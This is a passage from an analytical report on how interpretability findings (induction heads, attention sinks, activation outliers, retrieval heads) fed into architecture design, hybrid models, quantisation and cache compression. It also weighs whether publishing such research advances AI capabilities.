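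*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov et al., 2025) similarly reports that optimisers that use only the sign of each number in an update could beat AdamW when they processed a lot of text at each step, but lost this advantage in larger models. Semenov's and Wen's teams disagreed about which optimisers were best overall. Wen's team attributes this largely to hardware, because its 128 chips favoured large batches of text and the few chips Semenov's team used favoured small ones. So a result from a university's equipment may not apply to a company's cluster, even for the same model.

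Gundlach and colleagues describe an improvement by a function f(C), where a developer using the new method needs computing power of only C/f(C) to match what the old method achieves with C. If f is constant, a small test correctly predicts the benefit at any scale. If f falls towards 1 as C grows, the gain disappears, and if f rises, a small test underestimates it. In their experiments, a modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network, at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. A team that can test only small models may therefore discard the ideas that matter most. The gains from separate changes also overlap. Multiplying them predicted an advantage of 21.7 times over the LSTM, but the changes together achieved only 7.9.

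According to *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), a fair test needs a grid of training runs that vary both model size and the amount of text per parameter. This takes a lot of computing power, because the amount needed for a run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If both grow tenfold, the run needs a hundred times as much. The largest model that Wen and colleagues trained, with eight times the usual text, took roughly 680 times as much computing power as their smallest run. A model with 100 billion parameters and the same ratio of text to parameters would take about 7,000 times as much as that largest model. Few organisations can therefore afford to test which published ideas work in large models.

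Even a gain that holds at scale may not enter a deployed system. In 2025, most developers of large models still used AdamW, despite years of claims that other optimisers were faster. One exception was the Chinese company Moonshot, which trained its Kimi K2 model with a variant of Muon. Deployment again depends on both pipeline and motive, because engineers have to fit the new method into existing software and risk an expensive training run on it. The motive grows with the budget, since a 9% saving is worth $900 on a $10,000 run and $9 million on a $100 million run. The organisations that can test an idea at scale therefore also have the most reason to make it work.

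### Whether a low rate of use is reassuring

Publishing findings can contribute substantially to capabilities even if few of them complete the path, because the total effect also depends on how many findings there are and how large the gains are. For example, if 990 out of 1,000 findings lead to nothing, nine cut the cost of training by 1% each and one cuts it by 30%, together they reduce the cost by about 36%, mostly because of that one finding.

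Progress in AI training has been similarly uneven. Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested in small models gave less than a twofold gain. They estimate that two changes, the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. They extrapolated this estimate from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. It is evidence that a few ideas can produce most of the gains, but neither of these two changes came from research on model internals.

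Rare successes are also hard to rule out by checking a sample. If 1 finding in 100 led to a large gain, someone who traced 300 random findings would still have a 5% chance of seeing none. Successes would be hardest to trace inside companies, which are best equipped to complete the steps and have the least reason to report doing so.

This argument has limits. When a saving is very large, many teams are probably looking for it already, so publishing it may bring it forward by only a few months. Safety benefits could be just as uneven, with one finding leading to a crucial test for deception and most others leading to nothing. A low average rate of use is therefore weak evidence about the total effect in either direction. Individual findings that may have led to large gains, such as the work on induction heads that preceded the H3 architecture, are more informative.

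## Architecture designers: from induction heads to hybrid models

In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that a small mechanism, the induction head, gives transformers much of their ability to learn from context. By December, researchers at Stanford and Buffalo had used the idea to design an alternative to attention. This is the best-documented case of architecture designers using research on model internals. Several of the largest open-weight models now use no full attention in most of their layers, though it is unclear how much the Anthropic paper influenced them.

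### How two attention heads form an induction head

If a text contains "Marie Curie" and "Marie" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that "Curie" comes next. For any tokens A and B, it continues the sequence A B … A with B.

This takes two attention heads in different layers. At every position, a previous-token head in the earlier layer attends mostly to the token before and copies information about it forward. The vector at "Curie" then also contains the information that "Marie" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from this added information and its query from the current token. When "Marie" appears again, its query matches the key at "Curie", and the head copies "Curie" into the prediction. A one-layer model cannot do this, because the keys depend on what an earlier head has written into the residual stream.

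Language models predict the 500th token of a text better than the 50th because they have more context. Olsson and colleagues used the size of this improvement to measure in-context learning. They hypothesized that induction heads produce most in-context learning in transformers of every size. For this to be true in large models, the heads would have to match similar tokens as well as identical ones. The team found heads that do this, including some that helped with translation.

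The team followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models with at least two layers, in-context learning improved abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers altered the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match.

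"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without feed-forward blocks, but as medium and only correlational for large models. A designer needed only the weaker suspicion that an architecture that cannot complete A B … A with B would be bad at language.

### Turning the finding into a test

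Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, applied this suspicion to state space models, a cheaper alternative to attention. A state space layer reads one token at a time and keeps a state x of fixed size:

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the input at token i, y_i is the output, and A, B, C and D are matrices that stay the same for every token. Because the state does not grow, generating each new token takes the same amount of computation regardless of text length, and the layer needs no key-value cache. In training, the layer can process a whole text at once as a convolution, a weighted sum over earlier inputs. The computation for N tokens then grows as N log N, compared with N² for attention. But state space models predicted text worse than transformers, and it was unclear whether they lacked some ability or had just received less tuning and hardware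 support.

Fu and colleagues used two toy tasks to look for a missing ability. In the induction task, a special token appears once in a random sequence and again at the end, and the model must give the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2". The table shows how two-layer models did on these tasks, and how well larger models with the same layers predicted ordinary text.

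| Layer | Induction task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on text | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – | – |
| S4D, a standard state space layer | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3, the new layer | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

From the failures of the two older layers, Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models could not reliably remember the token after a particular event or compare tokens across a text. They designed H3 to do both. Like attention, it computes queries Q, keys K and values V from its input. It then combines them as

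Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. SSM_shift is a state space memory that moves its contents along by one place at every token, so it can output the previous token's key. SSM_diag is a memory that can hold a value for the rest of the text. The next table follows a simplified version of the layer through the sequence "a 3 c 4 a", in the channel that handles the key a.

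| Step | a | 3 | c | 4 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key signal K | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| K after the shift | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplied by the value V | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running total in the diagonal memory | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Multiplied by the query Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The shift acts as the previous-token head, and multiplying by the query acts as the induction head. The designers learned from research on model internals what the layer had to do, but they built it from earlier work on sequence models. The multiplications came from linear attention, an older approximation of attention that drops the softmax, and the two memories were variants of existing state space layers.

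### How much the finding contributed to the hybrid

Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The text models in the table have 12 layers and about 125 million parameters, and each trained on 50 billion tokens. H3 alone scored 0.4 points worse than the transformer, while Gated State Spaces scored 3.4 points worse. A hybrid of H3 with attention in two of the 12 layers beat the transformer by 1.0 point. Fu and colleagues then scaled the hybrid up to 2.7 billion parameters. A 1.3-billion-parameter version generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of the same size.

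The older Gated State Spaces layer fails both toy tasks, but with two attention layers it reaches 19.8, also better than the transformer. Adding attention shrinks H3's advantage over it from 3.0 points to 0.2. The layer that Fu and colleagues designed around induction heads therefore seems to account for only about a fifth of the hybrid's lead over the transformer. Combining this kind of layer with attention was not new either. *Long Range Language Modeling via Gated State Spaces* (2022) had appeared six months earlier, and later researchers cited both it and H3 as designs that needed added attention to match transformers.

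A likely explanation is that the two attention layers supply the recall, so it hardly matters whether the other ten can. The diagnosis could then be correct even though the new layer was mostly unnecessary. The comparison covers only one model size, and a difference of 0.2 may be partly chance. Gated State Spaces also scored lower than S4D on both toy tasks but predicted text better, so the toy tasks ranked these two older layers wrongly.

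The hybrid's lead over transformers also depended on which transformer it was compared with. Fu and colleagues compared their larger models mainly with publicly available ones such as GPT-Neo. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) later reported that the largest H3 hybrid averaged 58.0% on six standard tests, ahead of GPT-Neo at 56.5% but behind Pythia, a newer transformer of about the same size, at 59.1%.

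### What later designers took from induction heads

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) credits research on internals more explicitly than the papers on the other designs that followed. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues chose their design tasks from a set "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They also cited Olsson and colleagues as evidence that language processing needs only a small part of what attention can do, which made a replacement that needed less computation seem possible. Hyena extends H3 by alternating multiplications with convolutions as long as the text. At 335 million parameters, it matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation and no attention layers.

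Gu and Dao credited research on model internals with part of the intuition behind Mamba. They drew on two toy tasks. One was the induction task. The other, selective copying, came from older work on the memory of recurrent networks and requires a model to reproduce some tokens while ignoring the irregular gaps between them. Gu and Dao made the state space matrices B and C, and the rate at which the state updates, depend on the current token, so a Mamba layer can store an important token and skip a filler word. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba still solved the induction task perfectly at a million tokens, while no other model they tried worked beyond twice the training length.

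They also disagreed with Fu and colleagues about why H3 worked, arguing that multiplying signals at one position cannot adjust for varying distances between tokens. H3 scored 57.0% on selective copying, but 99.7% once they put Mamba's selective memory inside the H3 block. In language models with about 350 million parameters, the same replacement reduced perplexity from 10.30 to 8.95, a much larger gain than the 0.2 points in the H3 hybrid. It also corrected a weakness in H3 that the induction task had not revealed.

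In the same month, *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) showed that the recall test had been too easy. They trained 17 models and found that attention beat the convolution-based designs by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. About 82% of the gap came from tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the text, such as "Curie" when "Marie Curie" has already appeared, although these made up only 6.4% of the text. On such tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters did better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion. H3 and Hyena had passed the earlier test because each text contained only one query, always in the same place, and used a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Real text requires many recalls, at varying distances and with a large vocabulary.

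Arora and colleagues then built a deliberately simple convolution layer and tested it in models with about 360 million parameters. The convolution model had a perplexity of 11.01, compared with 9.44 for a transformer. Adding three attention layers lowered it to 8.59, which confirms that a hybrid can beat a transformer without H3's specially designed layer. When they restricted the added attention to tokens that had already occurred in the text, perplexity was 9.54, compared with 12.94 when they used random tokens instead. This is good evidence that attention layers improve a hybrid mainly through recall.

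Researchers studied associative recall long before induction heads. Arora and colleagues trace it to work on memory from 1969 and 1982 and to neural-network studies from 2014 and 2016, and Fu and colleagues cited the 2016 study for their version of the task. A designer could have run the same test without Anthropic's paper, but the paper gave a reason to expect that a toy task would matter for language. According to Arora and colleagues, designers adopted recall as a tool because earlier research had linked it to in-context learning.

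These credits also come from papers with overlapping authorship. Tri Dao co-wrote the H3, Hyena and Mamba papers, and Christopher Ré co-wrote the H3, Hyena and Zoology papers. The credits show that one circle of researchers took the idea seriously, but they are little evidence of how many others did.

Outside this circle, developers used induction heads more to explain designs they had already built. *Jamba* (2024) describes a hybrid of Mamba and attention in which only one layer in eight uses attention. A pure Mamba model had trouble learning from examples in the prompt, but the hybrid did not. The developers suggested that induction heads explained the difference and found 12 of them in the attention layers of a smaller hybrid, though they called this evidence anecdotal.

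### Hybrid models in current use

Companies needed tests at a larger scale before they could rely on hybrids. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compares hybrids with transformers at scales above 7 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, and cites Zoology's simple hybrid as one of its precedents. Hybrids have since spread to some of the largest open-weight models.

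| Model | Date | Main replacement for attention | Share of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Mamba-2 | Far more than attention |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Kimi Delta Attention | 69 of 93 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 of every 4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | September 2026 | Kimi Delta Attention | 34 of 45 |
| AliceAI 80B | November 2026 | Kimi Delta Attention | 3 of every 4 |

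The chip company Nvidia uses Mamba-2 layers to avoid most of the overhead of attention's growing cache, as *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the model's announcement (Kimi, 2026). SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* takes K3's layer counts from the published model card. The layer count for GLM-5.3-Flash comes from the journalist 李 (2026), in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*. Developers of the leading closed models do not usually publish such details, so it is unclear how common hybrids are among those models.

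Hybrid models can greatly reduce the cache. *dQwen3.5* (2026) lists 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. If only 8 of the 32 layers in the first section's cache example kept keys and values, a 100,000-token text would need about 13 gigabytes instead of 52, plus a small fixed amount for the other layers. *Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) reports up to 75% less cache and up to six times the generation speed at a million tokens, with better results than full attention under the same training recipe.

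The Qwen Team (2026), in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, also found that hybrids performed better than full attention alone. The team trained three versions of a model with 25 billion parameters and averaged each version's scores on nine benchmarks. The version with only full attention scored 49.9%. A hybrid of full attention and layers that attended only to the last 128 tokens scored 51.2%, and a hybrid of full attention and Gated DeltaNet scored 53.8%. The team cautions that this comparison does not isolate which component caused the improvement.

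Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention both keep a matrix S that associates keys with values. For each token with key k and value v, the layer computes

S̃ = αS

S_new = S̃ + βk(v − S̃ᵀk)ᵀ

The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the token. The first line fades old information. In the second, S̃ᵀk is the value already stored under the key, so the layer writes only the difference between the new value and the stored one. In the simplified H3 example, reading "a 3" a second time would raise the stored total to 6. With this rule, the layer would add nothing, because the 3 is already stored, and would still return 3. Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate α for each row of the matrix, so it can forget more selectively. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports choosing it over Gated DeltaNet after tests in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, where it improved mathematics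 scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

The origins of both layers can be explained without induction heads. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) traces the update rule to work from 1960 and 2021, before Olsson and colleagues' paper. In *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention*, Dborin (2026) derives the layer from ordinary attention through linear attention and Gated DeltaNet, without H3. The Qwen Team justifies its hybrid by the computing resources attention requires and the need for exact retrieval, and does not mention induction heads.

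H3's shift memory may survive in these models. Gated DeltaNet, which builds on Mamba-2, applies a short convolution to its queries, keys and values. This mixes each token with the few before it, much as H3's shift memory did. Gu and Dao made Mamba by combining H3's block with a transformer's feed-forward block, and *Towards Universality* (2024) found that the convolution in a trained Mamba model did the job of a previous-token head. But Gu and Dao describe H3's shift as a standard local convolution, so later designers could easily have added one without knowing about induction heads.

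Later evidence better supports the importance of recall. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that three teams independently settled on three linear layers for every attention layer. A one-to-one ratio of linear to attention layers wastes memory on the cache, while a seven-to-one ratio weakens recall.

### Whether the gain lasted, and who could use the finding

In 2023, some people worried about publishing interpretability research pointed to H3 as the first real example of the danger. A sceptic replied that none of the capability advances whose authors credited interpretability had contributed to state-of-the-art models or lasted as models grew. The sceptic argued that adding computing power and data usually works better than building structure into a network.

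This judgment still looks right for H3 itself, since none of the models in the table uses its layer, but it would have failed as a prediction about hybrids. Moonshot's K3 is about a thousand times as large as the biggest H3 model, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* points out that its successor K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps all 69 of K3's Kimi Delta Attention layers. That doesn't make the success of hybrids a product of interpretability, because designers had combined attention with cheaper layers before H3, the newest layers come largely from an older line of work, and very simple hybrids also beat transformers in small tests. Anthropic's finding probably helped a few groups locate their models' weakness sooner, which may have brought today's models forward by a few months or not at all.

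Even so, the case shows that designers could use the finding quickly and without a frontier laboratory's computing power. H3 appeared less than ten months after the Anthropic paper. Its designers trained their models on one machine with 16 graphics processors or on a cluster of eight-processor machines, and wrote that they lacked the resources to tune their larger models properly.

Their main advantage was expertise in sequence models. They knew how to build a memory that shifts its contents, train it efficiently as a convolution, and write fast low-level code for graphics processors. State space models needed fewer operations than transformers on long texts but were slower in practice. Code by Fu and colleagues doubled the speed of an existing state space model on a standard benchmark. Mamba depended on such skills even more. Its matrices vary from token to token, so it can't use the convolution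 shortcut, and earlier designers had avoided such models because they were too slow. Gu and Dao's replacement for the convolution ran 20 to 40 times as fast as a standard implementation.

They also had more reason than most readers to use the finding, because their models couldn't do what induction heads do. Transformers form induction heads on their own during training, so a company satisfied with transformers had nothing to fix. Most safety researchers understood the circuit but had no rival architecture to improve.

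Later adopters needed different resources. Moonshot first tried Kimi Delta Attention in a model with 48 billion parameters, then used it in one almost 60 times as large, which took computing power and a training pipeline that few universities have. Moonshot had released its code and trained models in October 2025, and the developers of GLM-5.3-Flash and AliceAI adopted the layer within about a year without having to repeat the research behind it.

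Interpretability researchers have begun to study hybrid models. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that their attention layers look up earlier information, while their linear layers help construct the query that determines what is looked up. This finding may be more directly useful to hybrid designers than induction heads were to transformer developers, because hybrid designers still have to choose how many attention layers to include and where to put them.

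## Efficiency and hardware researchers: using what models waste

Efficiency researchers can often apply a finding to an existing model, whereas architecture designers had to build and train new models before they could benefit from induction heads. Efficiency researchers try to get the same output from less memory, computation or energy, so they can use evidence about which stored values a model needs and how precisely it needs them. Findings about attention sinks, outlier activations and retrieval heads have all helped reduce these requirements. However, efficiency researchers made many of these discoveries themselves while investigating why a more efficient version of a model had failed.

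### Why heads attend to the first token

An attention head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant, because softmax gives it positive weights that sum to one. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), an early study of Google's language model BERT, reports that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to a marker that separates passages of text. One head that handles nouns attended mostly to the marker when the current word was not a noun. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to the marker made little difference to the output. The researchers suspected that attending to the marker was a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing.

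Models that generate text use their first few tokens in the same way, since every later position can attend to them. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 6 and nine other tokens a score of 0. Because e⁶ is about 403 and e⁰ is 1, the first token gets 403/412, or 98% of the weight, and the others get 0.24% each. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If the program then deletes the first token from the cache to save memory, the nine remaining tokens get 11% each, about 46 times as much as before, and the head adds a mixture of irrelevant information.

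Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found, in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, that models predict text far worse when the cache keeps only the most recent tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B rose to 5,158 with a cache of the latest 1,024 tokens, but was 5.40 when the cache held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their meaning.

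Xiao and colleagues called the resulting method StreamingLLM. It requires no retraining and kept several families of models stable over texts of 4 million tokens. In the first section's example, a cache of 1,024 tokens takes about half a gigabyte, compared with 52 gigabytes for the whole text of 100,000 tokens. They also report generating tokens up to 22.2 times as fast, but the comparison is with recomputing the whole window for every new token, the only alternative they found with acceptable quality.

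In a test that imitated a long chat, Llama-2-70B with StreamingLLM answered 91.4% of easy science questions correctly when they arrived in one continuous stream. It scored 91.3% when it got each question separately, and 0.1% on the stream with a plain window. StreamingLLM does not let a model remember what has left the cache, so it suits a long conversation about recent matters better than a question about page 3 of a long report.

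### How later models built the remedy in

Keeping four real tokens is a workaround for models that have already been trained. Xiao and colleagues also trained small models with a special sink token at the start of every text, and one such token was then enough. Another remedy, which Evan Miller proposed in 2023 as "softmax off by one", adds 1 to the denominator of softmax so that the weights can sum to less than one. A more flexible version learns a number s for each head:

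weight of token j = e^(a_j) / (e^s + Σ e^(a_k))

where a_j is the score of token j. With s = 6 and nine tokens that score 0, the tokens together get only 9/412, or about 2%, of the weight. The head can do nothing without needing a real token to attend to.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes such a learned number in every attention head and cites both off-by-one attention and attention sinks as similar ideas. These open-weight models alternate full-attention layers with layers that attend only to a band of 128 tokens, which soon excludes the first token. The remedy may be incomplete, since *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) notes that the learned sink has no value vector of its own and suggests that the models still use massive activations at the first token to supply constant information.

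The phone maker Xiaomi used OpenAI's formula in a model with 309 billion parameters, in which 39 of 48 layers attend only to the last 128 tokens. According to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), this design shrinks the cache for long texts nearly sixfold. Xiaomi tested the learned sink separately in a model with 32 billion parameters. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 57.3% with full attention in every layer. A hybrid with 128-token windows scored 54.9% without the sink and 58.3% with it. On a test of difficult reasoning, full attention scored 54.7%, and the sink raised the hybrid's score from 52.4% to 56.1%. This is unusually direct evidence of a capability gain, because the two hybrids differed only in the sink. Xiaomi acknowledged that the theory behind sinks was unsettled and relied on the measured result.

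The sink does not always compensate for the lost attention. *InfiX-V1* (2026) used the same formula, but its model still got worse when windowed layers simply replaced three of every four full-attention layers. The model needed more key-value heads in the windowed layers to come close to full-attention performance again.

Alibaba's Qwen Team reached a different remedy by trial and error. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared over 30 ways of adding gates to attention. The best one multiplies a head's output Y by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token's vector X:

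Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and W is a learned matrix. A gate near zero switches the head off for that token. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate reduced the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average size of the largest activations from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, and the gate added less than 2% to running time. When the team extended the models' context to 128,000 tokens, gated models scored 58.8 on a long-text test and ungated ones scored 31.7.

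Qiu and colleagues examined attention sinks only after finding that the gate worked, while trying to explain why. They attribute the gain to the gate's non-linearity and its ability to switch outputs off. Research on sinks therefore helped them understand their design more than it helped them find it.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 210 studies, found a similar order. Work on exploiting sinks began in 2023, detailed work on their mechanism in 2024, and systematic attempts to remove them in 2025. The survey describes the removal methods as building on the work on mechanisms, but researchers first put sinks to practical use before most of that work was done.

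### How one large value spoils the rounding

Quantisation saves memory and energy by storing numbers in fewer bits. It matters particularly to chip designers. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023) reports that adding 8-bit integers is about 30 times as energy-efficient as adding 32-bit floating-point numbers and needs about 1/120 of the chip area.

A simple 8-bit method divides the largest absolute value in a list by 127 and rounds every number to the nearest multiple of the result. Dettmers (2022), in *llm int8 and emergent features*, shows what happens when one of the values is −67:

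| Original | Rounded without −67.0 | Rounded with −67.0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| −0.23 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.53 |
| −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.53 |
| −0.29 | −0.28 | −0.53 |
| −2.11 | −2.11 | −2.11 |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| −67.0 | – | −67.0 |

The outlier widens the gap between steps from about 0.017 (2.11/127) to about 0.53 (67/127). Three numbers round to zero and four others become indistinguishable. The average error in the first nine numbers rises from about 0.003 to 0.14, and such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

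Researchers studying the internals of BERT found these outliers early. *BERT Busters* (2021) reported that disabling a few dimensions in the outputs of its layers, by changing less than 0.0001% of the model's parameters, seriously damages performance. Four months later, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort of the chip company Qualcomm reported in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (2021) that they had found the outliers while investigating why BERT failed in 8 bits. Rounding its weights did no harm, but rounding its activations reduced accuracy on one language task from 84.9% to 42.7%. They then kept one kind of activation at a time at full precision. Doing this for the sum after each feed-forward block restored accuracy to 82.6%, and they found extreme values in a few dimensions of that sum.

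*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) cited both papers and extended the work to much larger models. In models with about 6.7 billion parameters or more, outliers appeared in every layer. A text of about 2,000 tokens produced about 150,000 outliers, all in the same six dimensions. Setting those dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while removing six random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%. Deleting the outliers would therefore badly damage the model, but they were too large to round along with the other values.

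Because the outliers were confined to so few dimensions, Dettmers and colleagues could multiply those dimensions in 16 bits and the other 99.9% of values in 8 bits, then add the results. In a model with 13 billion parameters, simple 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, while their method kept it at 12.45. The method roughly halved the memory that large models needed.

The Qualcomm team wanted to prevent outliers from forming. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) traced them to attention heads that do nothing. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training keeps pushing such a head's scores further apart. The scores depend on vectors the model has already rescaled, and only an enormous value in the preceding feed-forward block is still large enough after rescaling to produce that gap. Outliers and attention sinks thus both originate in softmax,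 although later experiments, including those of Sun and colleagues, showed that a model can have either without the other.

Bondarenko and colleagues therefore changed softmax to allow exact zeros. In one version, a weight p becomes 1.03p − 0.03, and any weight below about 2.9% becomes zero, so that token adds nothing to the head's output. A standard BERT model's perplexity rose from 4.49 to 1,294 when they stored its weights and activations in 8 bits. With the new softmax, it rose only from 4.41 to 4.55. They also proposed a gate on attention, which Qiu and colleagues later called the closest work to their own. But the main tests used language models with at most 125 million parameters, so they gave little evidence about models a thousand times as large.

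Researchers continued to publish explanations of outliers after engineers had found ways to work around them. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes giving the attention heads of a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value, which then attracted most of their attention. In October 2026, Mao, Chen and colleagues reported in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single channel at the input of one feed-forward block controls whether massive activations appear. By then, 8-bit software that worked around outliers had been available for four years.

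The influence on low-precision training is harder to establish. Dettmers and colleagues suspected in 2022 that outliers could also make 16-bit training unstable, and *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that activations in Google's Gemma 3 exceeded the largest number one 16-bit format can hold. Qiu and colleagues trained a gated model at a learning rate at which the ungated one failed, and thought its smaller activations might be the reason. But Xiaomi, which trained MiMo-V2-Flash largely in 8 bits, credits its recipe to the Chinese company DeepSeek and does not mention outliers when explaining it.

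The small size of gpt-oss-120b is not good evidence of influence either. The model fits on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory because OpenAI stores most of its weights in 4.25 bits each. But the outlier problem mainly concerns activations, and the Qualcomm team had little trouble rounding weights.

### Finding the heads that need the whole text

StreamingLLM gives every head the same short cache, although some heads depend on distant text more than others. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) describes heads that copy information from far back in the input. To find them, researchers hide a sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask the model about it. A head gets credit for a token in the hidden sentence if its strongest attention is on that token when the model outputs the same token. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) defines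 a head's retrieval score as the share of the hidden sentence's tokens it gets credit for. A head that gets credit for seven of ten tokens scores 0.7 on that test.

The finding showed that some methods of shrinking the cache made models get facts wrong by discarding what the retrieval heads needed. The researchers recommended that future work on cache compression take these heads into account. They also found that models kept the same retrieval heads after further training for chat or longer texts, so a developer may not have to search again for every new version.

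*DuoAttention* (2024) followed six months later. It divides heads into retrieval heads, which keep the full cache, and streaming heads, which keep only the sink tokens and recent text. The saving depends on how many heads need the full cache. If a quarter of the heads in the first section's example need it and the others keep 1,024 tokens each, a text of 100,000 tokens takes about 13.5 gigabytes, compared with 52 for ordinary attention. The loss of accuracy depends on how reliably the test finds the retrieval heads, since a head that it misses loses access to most of the earlier text.

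Model developers can avoid this risk by deciding the division before training. In Xiaomi's test of 32-billion-parameter models, the hybrid with 128-token windows scored 89.4% on retrieval from texts of about 32,000 tokens, the same as full attention. With 512-token windows, the score fell to 84.7%. Xiaomi suspects that very short windows force a clearer division of labour, in which only the full-attention layers handle distant text.

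### How long each step took, and who took it

| Finding | Use | Lag | Who took the step | Origin of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No-op" attention in BERT, June 2019 | New softmax and gate by Bondarenko and colleagues, June 2023 | 4 years | Qualcomm | Internals research, and Qualcomm's own analysis |
| Outlier dimensions in BERT, May 2021 | 8-bit method by Dettmers and colleagues, August 2022 | 15 months | University of Washington, with Meta and Hugging Face | Internals research, and Qualcomm's debugging |
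| Attention sinks, September 2023 | StreamingLLM, September 2023 | None (same paper) | MIT and Meta, with others | Debugging of a short cache |
| Attention sinks, September 2023 | Learned sink in gpt-oss, August 2025 | 23 months | OpenAI | Debugging of a short cache |
| Gate against outliers, June 2023 | Tests by Qiu and colleagues at 15 billion parameters, May 2025 | 23 months | Alibaba, with universities | Qualcomm's analysis |
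| Retrieval heads, April 2024 | *DuoAttention*, October 2024 | 6 months | Efficiency researchers | Internals research |

These lags are measured between publication dates, so the actual work began earlier. They also do not show that the earlier paper caused the later one. Bondarenko and colleagues presented the BERT study as agreeing with their own observations, and Xiao and colleagues did not cite it. Even the retrieval-heads paper had a close connection to efficiency research. The reference list of *ART* (2026) names Guangxuan Xiao, the lead author of StreamingLLM, as one of that paper's authors.

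Several teams also found the same things at about the same time. Another group reported outliers in BERT concurrently with "BERT Busters". Dettmers and colleagues mention two other quantisation methods developed in parallel with theirs, one of which worked without loss on a 20-billion-parameter model. Miller's off-by-one softmax, Qualcomm's new softmax and StreamingLLM all appeared in 2023. If any one of these papers had remained private, efficiency researchers would probably have lost months rather than years.

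This weakens the argument that publications by interpretability researchers caused the savings, though knowledge of model internals may still have been important. The Qualcomm team did its own internals research, with a practical aim, when it compared attention patterns, value vectors and outliers to explain what a head was doing. Efficiency researchers could probably have continued this work even if interpretability groups had published nothing.

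### Why these readers absorb findings quickly

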